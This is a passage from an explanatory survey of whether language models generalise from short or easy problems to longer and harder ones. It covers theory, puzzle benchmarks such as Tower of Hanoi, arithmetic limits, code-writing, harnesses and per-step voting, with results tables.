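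One proposed remedy is a vocabulary that grows with the problem. Each place in the input or the working gets its own label, called a signpost, and the network records a value only when it changes. With both, a transformer can in theory learn to carry out any computation at any length. In experiments, signposts and records of changes improved accuracy on longer problems for small transformers trained from scratch, and made prompts more effective for three open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This may help explain why the numbered steps in the 2022 coin stories worked so well.

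### Where the theory falls short

These guarantees apply "once the training inputs are long enough", which could mean very long inputs. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, calculate the necessary length for some idealised learners. If the learner always picks the smallest finite-state machine that fits the training data, and the true rule needs *c* states, inputs of up to 2*c* − 2 symbols are enough. Parity needs two states, even and odd, so strings of up to two bits are enough. Transformers trained on 20 bits still fail, because the machine with the fewest states is not simple for a transformer. For two-layer C-RASP programs, the bound grows so quickly with the number of attention heads that training on inputs of that length could be impractical.

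Training won't necessarily find a short program, even if one exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a short RASP program probably doesn't make a task easy to learn, because a large network with random starting weights is likely to mix many computations together. Addition in the usual order is a partial example. It has a program, though a long one, and the networks learned it only from carefully balanced data.

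Other architectures can extend how far training on small problems generalises. Looped transformers can repeat a RASP-L program as often as a problem requires, and *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) found that they did better than ordinary transformers on longer cases of copying, parity and addition. But in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) found that success varied greatly between training runs. They trained networks on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on up to 60. Some looped networks stayed accurate far beyond 20 digits, while others that did equally well on the training lengths failed just beyond them. Randomly varying the number of loops during training made the runs more alike, though not always more accurate. Like the LaMDA models with different training settings,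 these networks show that training may not reliably find a general procedure even when the architecture allows one.

Most of this theory concerns small networks trained from scratch. It does not cover how the skills and habits a language model acquires in pretraining affect what it learns from short problems.

### When "hard" means a harder exam

Some of the most encouraging results on easy-to-hard generalisation define difficulty differently. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues taught open models of up to 70 billion parameters with easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Models taught only with easy questions often did as well on the hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy data can be the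 better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes.

Training on easy questions can help a model answer college questions, despite the failures on long multiplications and bit strings. College questions are hard mostly because of the knowledge they require, which a large model may have picked up in pretraining. The model can learn from easy questions what kind of answer is wanted, and that applies equally to hard ones. Unlike long multiplications and bit strings, college questions don't require it to repeat a procedure more times than it has before. The coin-flip results are consistent with this explanation, since training helped on longer stories when the model could already do the task.

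The two kinds of study also measure success differently. Hase and colleagues compare a model trained on easy questions with one trained on hard questions, so the first can match the second while both get many hard questions wrong. In a size test, a model trained on the larger sizes would be nearly perfect, as GPT-3 was on every size of multiplication in its training data, and a model trained only on smaller sizes would be far behind.

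*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun et al., 2024) applied the idea to judging solutions. An evaluator was trained on human feedback for level 1 to 3 problems from the MATH competition set, then used to score attempts at levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the evaluator rated highest. It solved 52.5 per cent of a 500-problem test, although people had supervised only the easy problems. The evaluator judges one step at a time, and a step in a level 5 solution need not be longer than a step in a level 2 solution. The method also needs at least one correct solution among the 1,024, much as the Countdown scores needed only one success in 32 attempts.

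## Do reasoning models still fail as problems grow?

Researchers have mostly stopped giving exemplars when they test reasoning models. They state the rules of a task and pose it at a range of sizes, sometimes with one tiny solved case to show the answer format. The model has to rely on a procedure it learned in pretraining or reinforcement learning, and outsiders rarely know which problem sizes it trained on. The results therefore measure how large a problem that procedure can handle, but they can't show whether the model extends a method it has just seen.

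### Four puzzles at growing sizes

The best-known of these tests is in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), which used four puzzles that keep the same rules at every size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking task from 2024 in which the solver must interleave two stacks into one.

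The models listed every move, and a program checked each one. Each model had 25 attempts per size and up to 64,000 tokens. The table gives the approximate size at which accuracy reached or neared zero, though the exact size varied between models.

| Puzzle | Size | Fewest moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | *n* disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
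| Checker Jumping | *n* of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | *n* actors with agents | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | *n* blocks | roughly proportional to *n* | about 30 blocks |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On the easiest puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and wrote much less. The reasoning versions did better at middle sizes, and both scored zero at the largest. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini.

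The number of moves did not predict which puzzle would be hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, making its first error as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If they are right, the model's success on a puzzle depends on how often that puzzle appeared in its training data. A model with a general method for searching through moves would depend much less on having seen the puzzle before.

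They then put an algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same problem sizes. The result is informative for Hanoi, because the recursive algorithm fixes every move. It is much less informative for Checker Jumping, where the pseudocode is an exhaustive search that tries each legal move and backs up after a dead end, so the model still has to find the solution.

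### Were the puzzles a fair test?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply published within days, argues that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. The model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.

One objection is that the answers become too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the output limit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern and removed all sizes above 12 from the revised paper. But the models' accuracy had already collapsed at eight or nine disks, where the final list of moves takes only 2,500 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and proposes that the models chose to stop early. In a separate replication, one model broke off "to avoid making this too long".

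The revised paper has good evidence against token limits as the main explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Cutting the list short would leave the puzzle unfinished, but it wouldn't cause an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested Hanoi with up to eight disks, under a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

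The objection to River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original experiment marked models wrong for not finding one. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The finding still holds, because the models failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also objects to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. Hanoi needs many moves, but a simple rule determines each one. In Blocks World the solver must choose among many possible moves, and finding the shortest solution is far harder than finding any solution. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the shortest solution, while the prompt in the revised paper asks for any sequence that works. The objection is sound, and the contrast between River Crossing and Hanoi in the original data supports it. Shojaee and colleagues now say they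 use problem size to compare results within a puzzle, not between puzzles.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, although Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook example of recursion, so a model could write it from memory. The test therefore shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could work through the moves themselves. Together with the results from the prompt that supplied the algorithm, this suggests that the models failed at carrying out the method rather than discovering it.

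In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether long answers fail because a model picks each token partly at random. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most likely next token, and it did no better. On Hanoi it collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it still solved 18.2 per cent at that size and reached zero at nine. On Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks, against 44.1 per cent with sampling. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but errors could still build up over a long solution because a model's most likely next token can also be wrong.

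### A steady error rate can look like a cliff

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one. If every move carries the same risk of error, doubling the moves squares the chance of a perfect solution. A model that solved 90 per cent of puzzles at one size would solve 81 per cent with one more disk, then 66, 43, 18, 3 and 0.1 per cent as further disks were added. Plotted against the number of disks, these success rates look like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move.

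DeepSeek-R1's scores are compatible with this pattern. If it solved 18.2 per cent of puzzles with eight disks, a steady error rate would give a success rate of 3.3 per cent with nine. A model with that success rate would have about a 43 per cent chance of failing all 25 attempts, so the drop to zero is only weak evidence that R1 lacked a procedure.

A constant error rate per move fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. Its first mistake with ten disks often came around move 100, which suggests about one error in every hundred moves. At that rate it would have solved only 73 per cent of the puzzles with five disks, but it solved nearly all of them. Its moves therefore seem to become less reliable as the puzzle grows.

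Claude also sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the whole solution for ten, so a solver that followed the same procedure with the same error rate at both sizes would do equally well on those shared moves. Some of the difference may be chance, since first mistakes vary widely even at a steady error rate. If chance doesn't explain all of it, the size of the puzzle is affecting the early moves, much as Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that extra bits at the end of a string spoiled the first steps of a parity calculation.

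Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a reason why steps might get worse with length. In their account, attention gives slightly wrong weight to every item in the text, and these small errors mostly push in the same direction. They add up as the text grows, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is then

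*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q* ÷ (2*rc*²)) ÷ Γ(*q*/2)

where *r* reflects the amount of noise per token, *q* is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. When *q* is 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

*a* = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

The table compares this curve, with *r* = 0.0001, to a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100. All figures are percentages.

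| Length | Accumulating noise | Steady error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 89 |
| 50 | 98 | 80 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 |
| 200 | 22 | 40 |
| 400 | 6 | 16 |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100 per cent for a while and then drops quickly. Raju and Netrapalli tested a formula for this pattern on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted nearly everywhere. In their Hanoi task, the model wrote only the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The prompt explained that the position of the lowest 1 in the move's binary number gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its lowest 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed for large *c*. They take the formula's fit as evidence that the collapse came from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

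A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines, so the fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause. It does undermine the common inference that Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) adopt as their main hypothesis in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They expect a model that follows an algorithm to decline gradually and a model that matches patterns to collapse abruptly. Yet they also point out that Hanoi solutions would collapse sharply if each step had a fixed chance of success. Such a solver can be following the algorithm throughout.

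Their experiment is more useful for how it sorts failures. They gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, at five or more levels of difficulty. They marked a complete answer that broke a rule as a "fail", and an attempt as a "collapse" if it produced no complete, readable answer within a token budget that did not increase with difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, all the models solved the first two levels. At the fourth, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed. Those models may have run out of tokens or stopped early, so their collapses are little evidence of how well they could make the moves.

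No model was best on every puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. GPT-5 Pro was the only model with a perfect record through all six levels of Boolean satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. If how far a model got depended on a general ability to carry out long procedures, the same models should have led on most puzzles.

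### Chains of equalities

Puzzles require both planning and execution. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that needs almost no planning. The prompt lists randomly chosen equalities between variables, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a3, and asks whether two variables are equal. The tests ranged from 2 to 144 variables, with varying numbers of equalities at each size. For 144 variables, the table shows each model's error rate at the number of equalities where that rate was highest.

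| Model | Reasoning | Highest error rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 | no | over 90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | no | about 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | about 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking mode | yes | about 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | about 1 |

DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning got 4.4 per cent of questions wrong when the list stated the equality directly. Its error rate rose to about 58 per cent when the answer needed two equalities and about 85 per cent when it needed three. Any two variables joined by a chain of equalities are equal, so the right answer to these questions is always yes, and with three equalities the model said no about 85 per cent of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues describe this as close to random, but random answers to a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time. The model apparently looked for the equality in the list and answered no if it wasn't there.

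DeepSeek-R1 did follow the chains, with an error rate of about 0.04 per cent for three equalities and 0.78 per cent for seven. If the error rate per step were constant, errors would only slightly more than double between three steps and seven. The nearly twentyfold increase shows that R1's steps were less reliable in longer chains, although rates this low probably depend on a handful of mistakes. R1's error rate rose above 10 per cent at the hardest settings with 200 variables. It also made more mistakes when one conversation contained ten questions about the same list.

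This is one of the few recent size tests that also tried exemplars. Worked examples of chaining two equalities barely helped V3.2 without reasoning, and stating the rules of equality also barely helped. Describing the task as finding connected points in a graph helped more. V3.2 therefore already had a better method available, and the prompt's wording affected whether it used that method.

### Proofs and programs of growing length

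*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, October 2026) joins existing coding problems into longer ones. In the first of four tasks, the model must fix several bugs that all affect the same files. In the second, it adds the annotations that let a checker called Verus prove a chain of functions correct. In the third, it works out how the running time of such a chain grows with the size of the input, and in the fourth, it decides whether two chains always give the same results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two leading models.

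| Task | Model | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 86.5 | 78.6 | – |
| Fixing bugs | Kimi K3 | 82.0 | 61.5 | 43.5 | – |
| Completing proofs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.0 | 69.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Completing proofs | Kimi K3 | 87.9 | 69.6 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| Running time | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 65.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Running time | Kimi K3 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 38.8 |
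| Same results | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Same results | Kimi K3 | 95.3 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 73.3 |

The running-time task is the clearest case of gradual decline. The model has to track how much data each function passes to the next. If a function returns *n*² items and the next one takes *m* log *m* steps on *m* items, the second takes about *n*² log *n* steps. A mistake about one function's output spoils the estimate for all the later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 68.8 per cent on one function to 35.0 per cent on ten. It would have fallen to about 2 per cent if it had to judge every function correctly and the judgements were independent. The answer is a single label out of seven, so some mistakes cancel or don't matter. With only 80 programs at each length, a score can be off by about ten points, and the differences between neighbouring lengths could be due to chance.

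Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, dropped from 53.8 per cent on one function to 3.8 per cent on two. Nearly all its failures were timeouts, in which the model never gave an answer, so the drop does not establish that it cannot combine skills. A larger budget might produce a very different curve.

Proof scores fell much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on single functions but 35 per cent on chains of three, where a constant error rate per function would have given 83 per cent. To prove a chain correct, the model must also show that each function's output meets the requirements of the next. Neither model proved a chain of ten correct. Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs at that length, but in each one the model had left out required parts of the specification and so proved something easier, which counts as a failure but not as a faulty proof.

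In Fang and colleagues' study of bug fixing, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug separately but failed more than a fifth of the groups of three. If the bugs were independent, it would have fixed every group too. All of its failures were on groups whose bugs it had fixed separately, as were 39 per cent of Kimi K3's. Groups are harder because the model must also work out which failing test belongs to which bug, and one repair can break another.

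When two chains of ten pairs of functions gave the same results, the models recognised this about half the time, down from over 97 per cent for single pairs. They still spotted differences almost perfectly. As the programs grew, the models answered "different" more often, so part of the decline comes from a growing bias toward that answer.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that failures on enormous outputs, such as long Hanoi solutions, are hard to interpret because token limits are mixed up with reasoning errors. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, they therefore set logic problems whose proofs take at most a few pages. Even so, models often wrote proofs with a faulty step that they correctly rejected when shown that step on its own. The models seem able to judge a single inference, but they apply the rules of logic less reliably while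 writing a proof.

### How long a sum can models do without tools?

A model with high average accuracy can still make mistakes on small problems, so *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures reliability by the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model gets every problem right. There are 100 multiplications of two numbers from 1 to 10, so a model that is 99 per cent accurate would be expected to get one wrong, which would put its horizon below 10. By this standard, the Qwen2.5 models, from 2024, had mostly mastered single-digit multiplication, and the largest had a longer horizon than the small ones.

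Models still fail at multiplication as the numbers get longer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that when models must answer without written steps, most get more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications right, but even the leading models fail at five digits. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports success with longer numbers, probably because its models could work through the problem. The leading models stayed above 50 per cent accuracy up to eight digits, smaller ones collapsed at four, and all of them failed at 15.

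Models can solve larger problems in addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and all of them did much worse on longer sums unless they could run code. The best models are close to reliable on sums of up to about 20 digits, as the top score of 99.8 per cent in Yan and colleagues' test showed, but the limit is lower for most models. These tests don't cover the newest models, which may be able to add longer numbers.

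Two kinds of mistake explain 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by a few digits. In a close-carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or doesn't carry when it adds up to 10. For example, a model might carry from the 0 + 9 column in 10 + 19 and give an answer in the thirties.

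Close-carry errors make accuracy fall gradually as sums get longer. Bie and colleagues found that, for some models, each close carry had about the same chance of going wrong regardless of the others. About a fifth of columns involve one, so a 20-digit sum has about four and a 100-digit sum about 20. With a 1 per cent risk at each, a model would get 96 per cent of the shorter sums right and 82 per cent of the longer ones. These errors also suggest that the model estimates each carry as it writes the answer from left to right, and that the estimate is least certain when the total is close to 10. If the model were adding column by column from the right, a total of 10 would be no harder than a total of 15.

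Misalignment errors depend on how digits are grouped in the model's input. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, with one or two left over if the number's length isn't a multiple of three. It was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so its accuracy rose and fell as the numbers grew. Neither a steady error rate nor accumulating noise would produce this pattern.

Raju and Netrapalli saw something similar in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results on ordinary addition did not fit their curve at all. The results did fit when the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. They suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for different lengths.

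They also made multiplication more reliable by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 became 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9, then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. This labelled each digit with its place, much like the letters that helped small transformers add longer numbers. With this prompt, Flash scored higher than it had before, and higher than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

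## What changes when the model can write code or hand off parts of the work?

If a model writes a program instead of working through every step itself, a computer does the repeating. This Python program solves the last-letter task:

```
result = ""
for word in words:
    result = result + word[-1]
print(result)
```

The program starts with an empty string, goes through the words in order and appends the last letter of each (`word[-1]`). The answer grows one letter at a time, as in least-to-most prompting, but without a separate call to the model for each word. The same four-line program handles a list of 4,000 words by running the loop 4,000 times.

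*Code Prompting* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on ChatGPT. The prompt contained no exemplars and asked for Python code that joins the last letters of the given words. Either a Python interpreter ran the code, or the model got its own code back and worked through it in writing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 lists at each length.

| Method | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
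|---|---|---|---|
| "Step by step" only | 71.0 | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| Chain of thought, two exemplars | 94.6 | 69.6 | 39.8 |
| Model follows its own code | 97.2 | 85.4 | 75.6 |
| Interpreter runs the code | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

With the interpreter, the model got three lists wrong at four words and one at each of the longer lengths, so the gap between short and long lists disappeared. Code also helped when the model followed it without an interpreter. At twelve words, this raised accuracy by 36 percentage points over chain of thought, probably because the loop avoids joining all the letters in one step. Running the code added another 24 points. Without the interpreter, accuracy still fell with length, and faster than it would have with a constant error rate per word. A constant rate would have given 92 per cent at twelve words.

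Hu and colleagues left out exemplars because the code for a short list is practically the same as the code for a long one, so an exemplar would have given away the answer. A longer list is therefore hardly a harder problem for a model that can write programs. Code helps less when the difficulty lies in understanding the question. On the GSM8K word problems, ChatGPT without exemplars scored 78.9 per cent with code and 81.6 per cent with a "step by step" prompt.

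The program also needs access to the words. If the model types the list into the program, its output still grows with the list, and even the leading models of 2026 make mistakes when copying long texts. Newer systems therefore keep the data in a file or variable that the program can read.

### When no program will do

Some steps can't be reduced to a few lines of code. For example, no short program can reliably decide whether a question asks for a person or a place, although a language model usually can. To sort thousands of questions, a system can give each model call only a few, so that every input is small and of a familiar size.

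In 2022, Hattie Zhou and colleagues tried an early version of handing off work, using addition. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, one model marked the sums in school word problems and a second model worked them out. The researchers enlarged the numbers so that answers averaged 7.2 digits instead of 2.4. The second model had the algorithmic addition procedure in its prompt and returned only the result, so the long working never entered the first model's text. A calculator would have done the sums perfectly, but they argued that calculators can't replace more abstract skills, such as simplifying an equation.

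The pair of models solved 55.8 per cent of the problems, against 27.4 per cent for one model with an ordinary chain of thought. Interference made the first model in the pair worse at setting up the problems, but the rise in the share of correct sums from 61.9 to 98.4 per cent more than made up for this. Both overall scores are almost exactly what one would expect if each problem needed two sums. Multiplying the share of problems set up correctly by the square of the share of correct sums gives 0.706 × 0.619² = 0.27 for the single model and 0.577 × 0.984² = 0.56 for the pair. Without the interference, the same calculation gives about 68 per cent for the pair.

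### Training on short tasks inside a harness

A harness is the program around a model that runs its code, stores information and passes it inputs. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether training inside a harness helps a model apply what it learns to longer tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer.

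The experiment compared four set-ups. The bare model reads the whole text. Pi is a coding agent that keeps the text in a file, searches it with typed commands and can send requests to helper agents. The third set-up, which I call code-only, keeps the text as a variable in a Python session and has no helpers. The Recursive Language Model, or RLM, has the same Python session plus a function that calls a language model, so a few lines of code can send hundreds of requests. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the long versions of the tasks, before and after training on a mixture of all six short versions.

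| Task | Times longer | Bare model | Pi | Code-only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right one of several similar passages (MRCRv2) | 64 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Follow links in a list of connections (GraphWalks) | 2–8 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Answer varied questions on long texts (LongBench Pro) | 8 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
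| Sort questions into types and compare the totals (OOLONG) | 8 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Find pairs of users whose questions fit a rule (OOLONG-Pairs) | 4 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Pick the best of many candidate answers (Ada-LEval) | 16 | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

After training, the RLM had the highest score on all six tasks. Before training, it did no better than the bare model on four of them, so the harness alone doesn't explain the result. In separate runs on single tasks, the bare model often scored higher than the harnesses on the short versions during training, but its gains did not carry over to the long ones. The code-only harness did well on GraphWalks, which a program can solve outright, but scored zero on OOLONG, where a model has to read every question.

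The comparison is less fair on some rows than on others. The MRCRv2 test texts have 2 to 4 million tokens, and the bare model's context window holds about 262,000. Zhang and colleagues stretched the window with a standard technique, but a score near zero on this test mostly means the model couldn't read the text. They also limited Pi to 100 helper calls on four of the tasks, after earlier runs overflowed the context window or ran out of time. On LongBench Pro, which mixes 25 types of question, the trained RLM beat the trained bare model by only 0.03.

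### Making every call look familiar

Zhang and colleagues attribute the RLM's success to its calls being "locally in-distribution". The whole task may be far longer than anything in training, but each call gives the model an input of a kind it can already handle.

In one OOLONG training example, the model had to say which of two types was more common among 787 questions. It wrote a program that cut the list into batches of 20, sent each batch to a separate call for labelling and counted the labels. That took 41 calls, one of them a trial. In the test it had 6,374 questions and wrote essentially the same program, which made 321 calls, again with no more than 20 questions to label in each.

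After training, the calls labelled 85.6 per cent of questions correctly on the short OOLONG tasks and 83.7 per cent on the long ones. At that rate about 1,000 of the 6,374 labels would be wrong, but the answer depends only on which total is larger, so many mistakes do no harm. A long last-letter list with that error rate would almost certainly be wrong, because every letter must be correct. Success on tasks like OOLONG is therefore weaker evidence that models can carry out long procedures reliably than the increase in length suggests.

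Repeating a familiar method doesn't help if the calls go wrong. On another OOLONG question, Pi asked a helper to use a typed command to count the lines with each of two labels, although the file contained no labels. The helper reported 12 and 1. Pi answered that the first label was more common, which happened to be right. In the test, with a file eight times longer, Pi made the same requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

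Zhang and colleagues express the two requirements as an inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1,

reward on long tasks ≥ 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ − *e*₃

where *e*₁ is how far the trained system falls short of a perfect reward on short tasks, *e*₂ measures how much the model's choice of program changes on long tasks, and *e*₃ is how much the reward changes when the same program runs on a long task instead of a short one. If the three are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the reward on long tasks is at least 0.8. In the Pi example *e*₂ was almost zero and *e*₃ was large. The inequality only adds up the possible losses, and whether they are small is a matter for experiment.

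### Storing the working outside the network

A model can also use a tool as memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks such as Mamba, whose memory has a fixed size, while a transformer's grows with the text. It proves that such a network must eventually fail on tasks whose number of possible answers keeps growing, even if it writes a chain of thought or makes a single tool call. A memory of *b* bits has only 2*ᵇ* states, and the network needs a different state for each answer it might go on to write.

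The limit disappears when the model can use a tool repeatedly. Malach and colleagues trained Mamba on additions of up to five digits, written as commands that read from and write to an external memory. It then added 1,000-digit numbers. Results on the Tower of Hanoi were more modest. The limit in the proof probably isn't what constrains Mamba at 1,000 digits, since storing such a number takes only about 3,300 bits. More practically, the tool lets each step use a few digits from anywhere in the number. The training data also showed the network which commands to issue, so it didn't have to discover the procedure.

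### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes handing off to its extreme by using a separate model call for each move of the Tower of Hanoi. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Each call received the previous move, the current position and a rule for choosing the next move. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk.

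A single call made a mistake roughly once in a thousand steps, which would ruin a million-step solution many times over. The system therefore asked for the same step several times and accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the vote picks the right answer is then

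*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 99 per cent and a lead of three votes, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in 970,000. The next table uses the formula to give the percentage chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

| Error rate of one call | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0 | 35 | 99.9 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
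| 1 per cent | 0 | 0 | 34 | 98.9 | over 99.9 |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.6 |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of 1 per cent, increasing the lead by one vote makes mistakes 99 times rarer, which is enough for a task about 99 times as long. The experiment used a lead of three.

Voting works much less well on longer pieces because two long answers rarely match exactly, as happened with GPT-4-Turbo's block-stacking plans in 2024. At the same 1 per cent error rate, the paper's cost formula implies that calls of 100 steps would cost 2.7 times as much as single-step calls, and calls of 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as much.

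The formula also assumes that different calls make different mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both. To keep repeated mistakes rare, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since answers that long were wrong about one time in ten. One step of the full run still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers shown for that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the largest disk for the top one.

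On Checker Jumping, voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* found steps that o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got wrong more than half the time, and on those steps voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each call is right 40 per cent of the time and the wrong calls all give the same answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2 per cent of the time. When the votes disagree, *LEAD* has the model write out eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before, and then votes on the step using those longer answers. These can reveal a wrong move, which may lead to a contradiction a few moves later. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, by the number of checkers of each colour.

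| Method | o4-mini, 11 | o4-mini, 12 | o4-mini, 13 | GPT-5.2, 14 | GPT-5.2, 15 | GPT-5.2, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| One call per move, with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 96 |
| Looking ahead when votes disagree | 100 | 56 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

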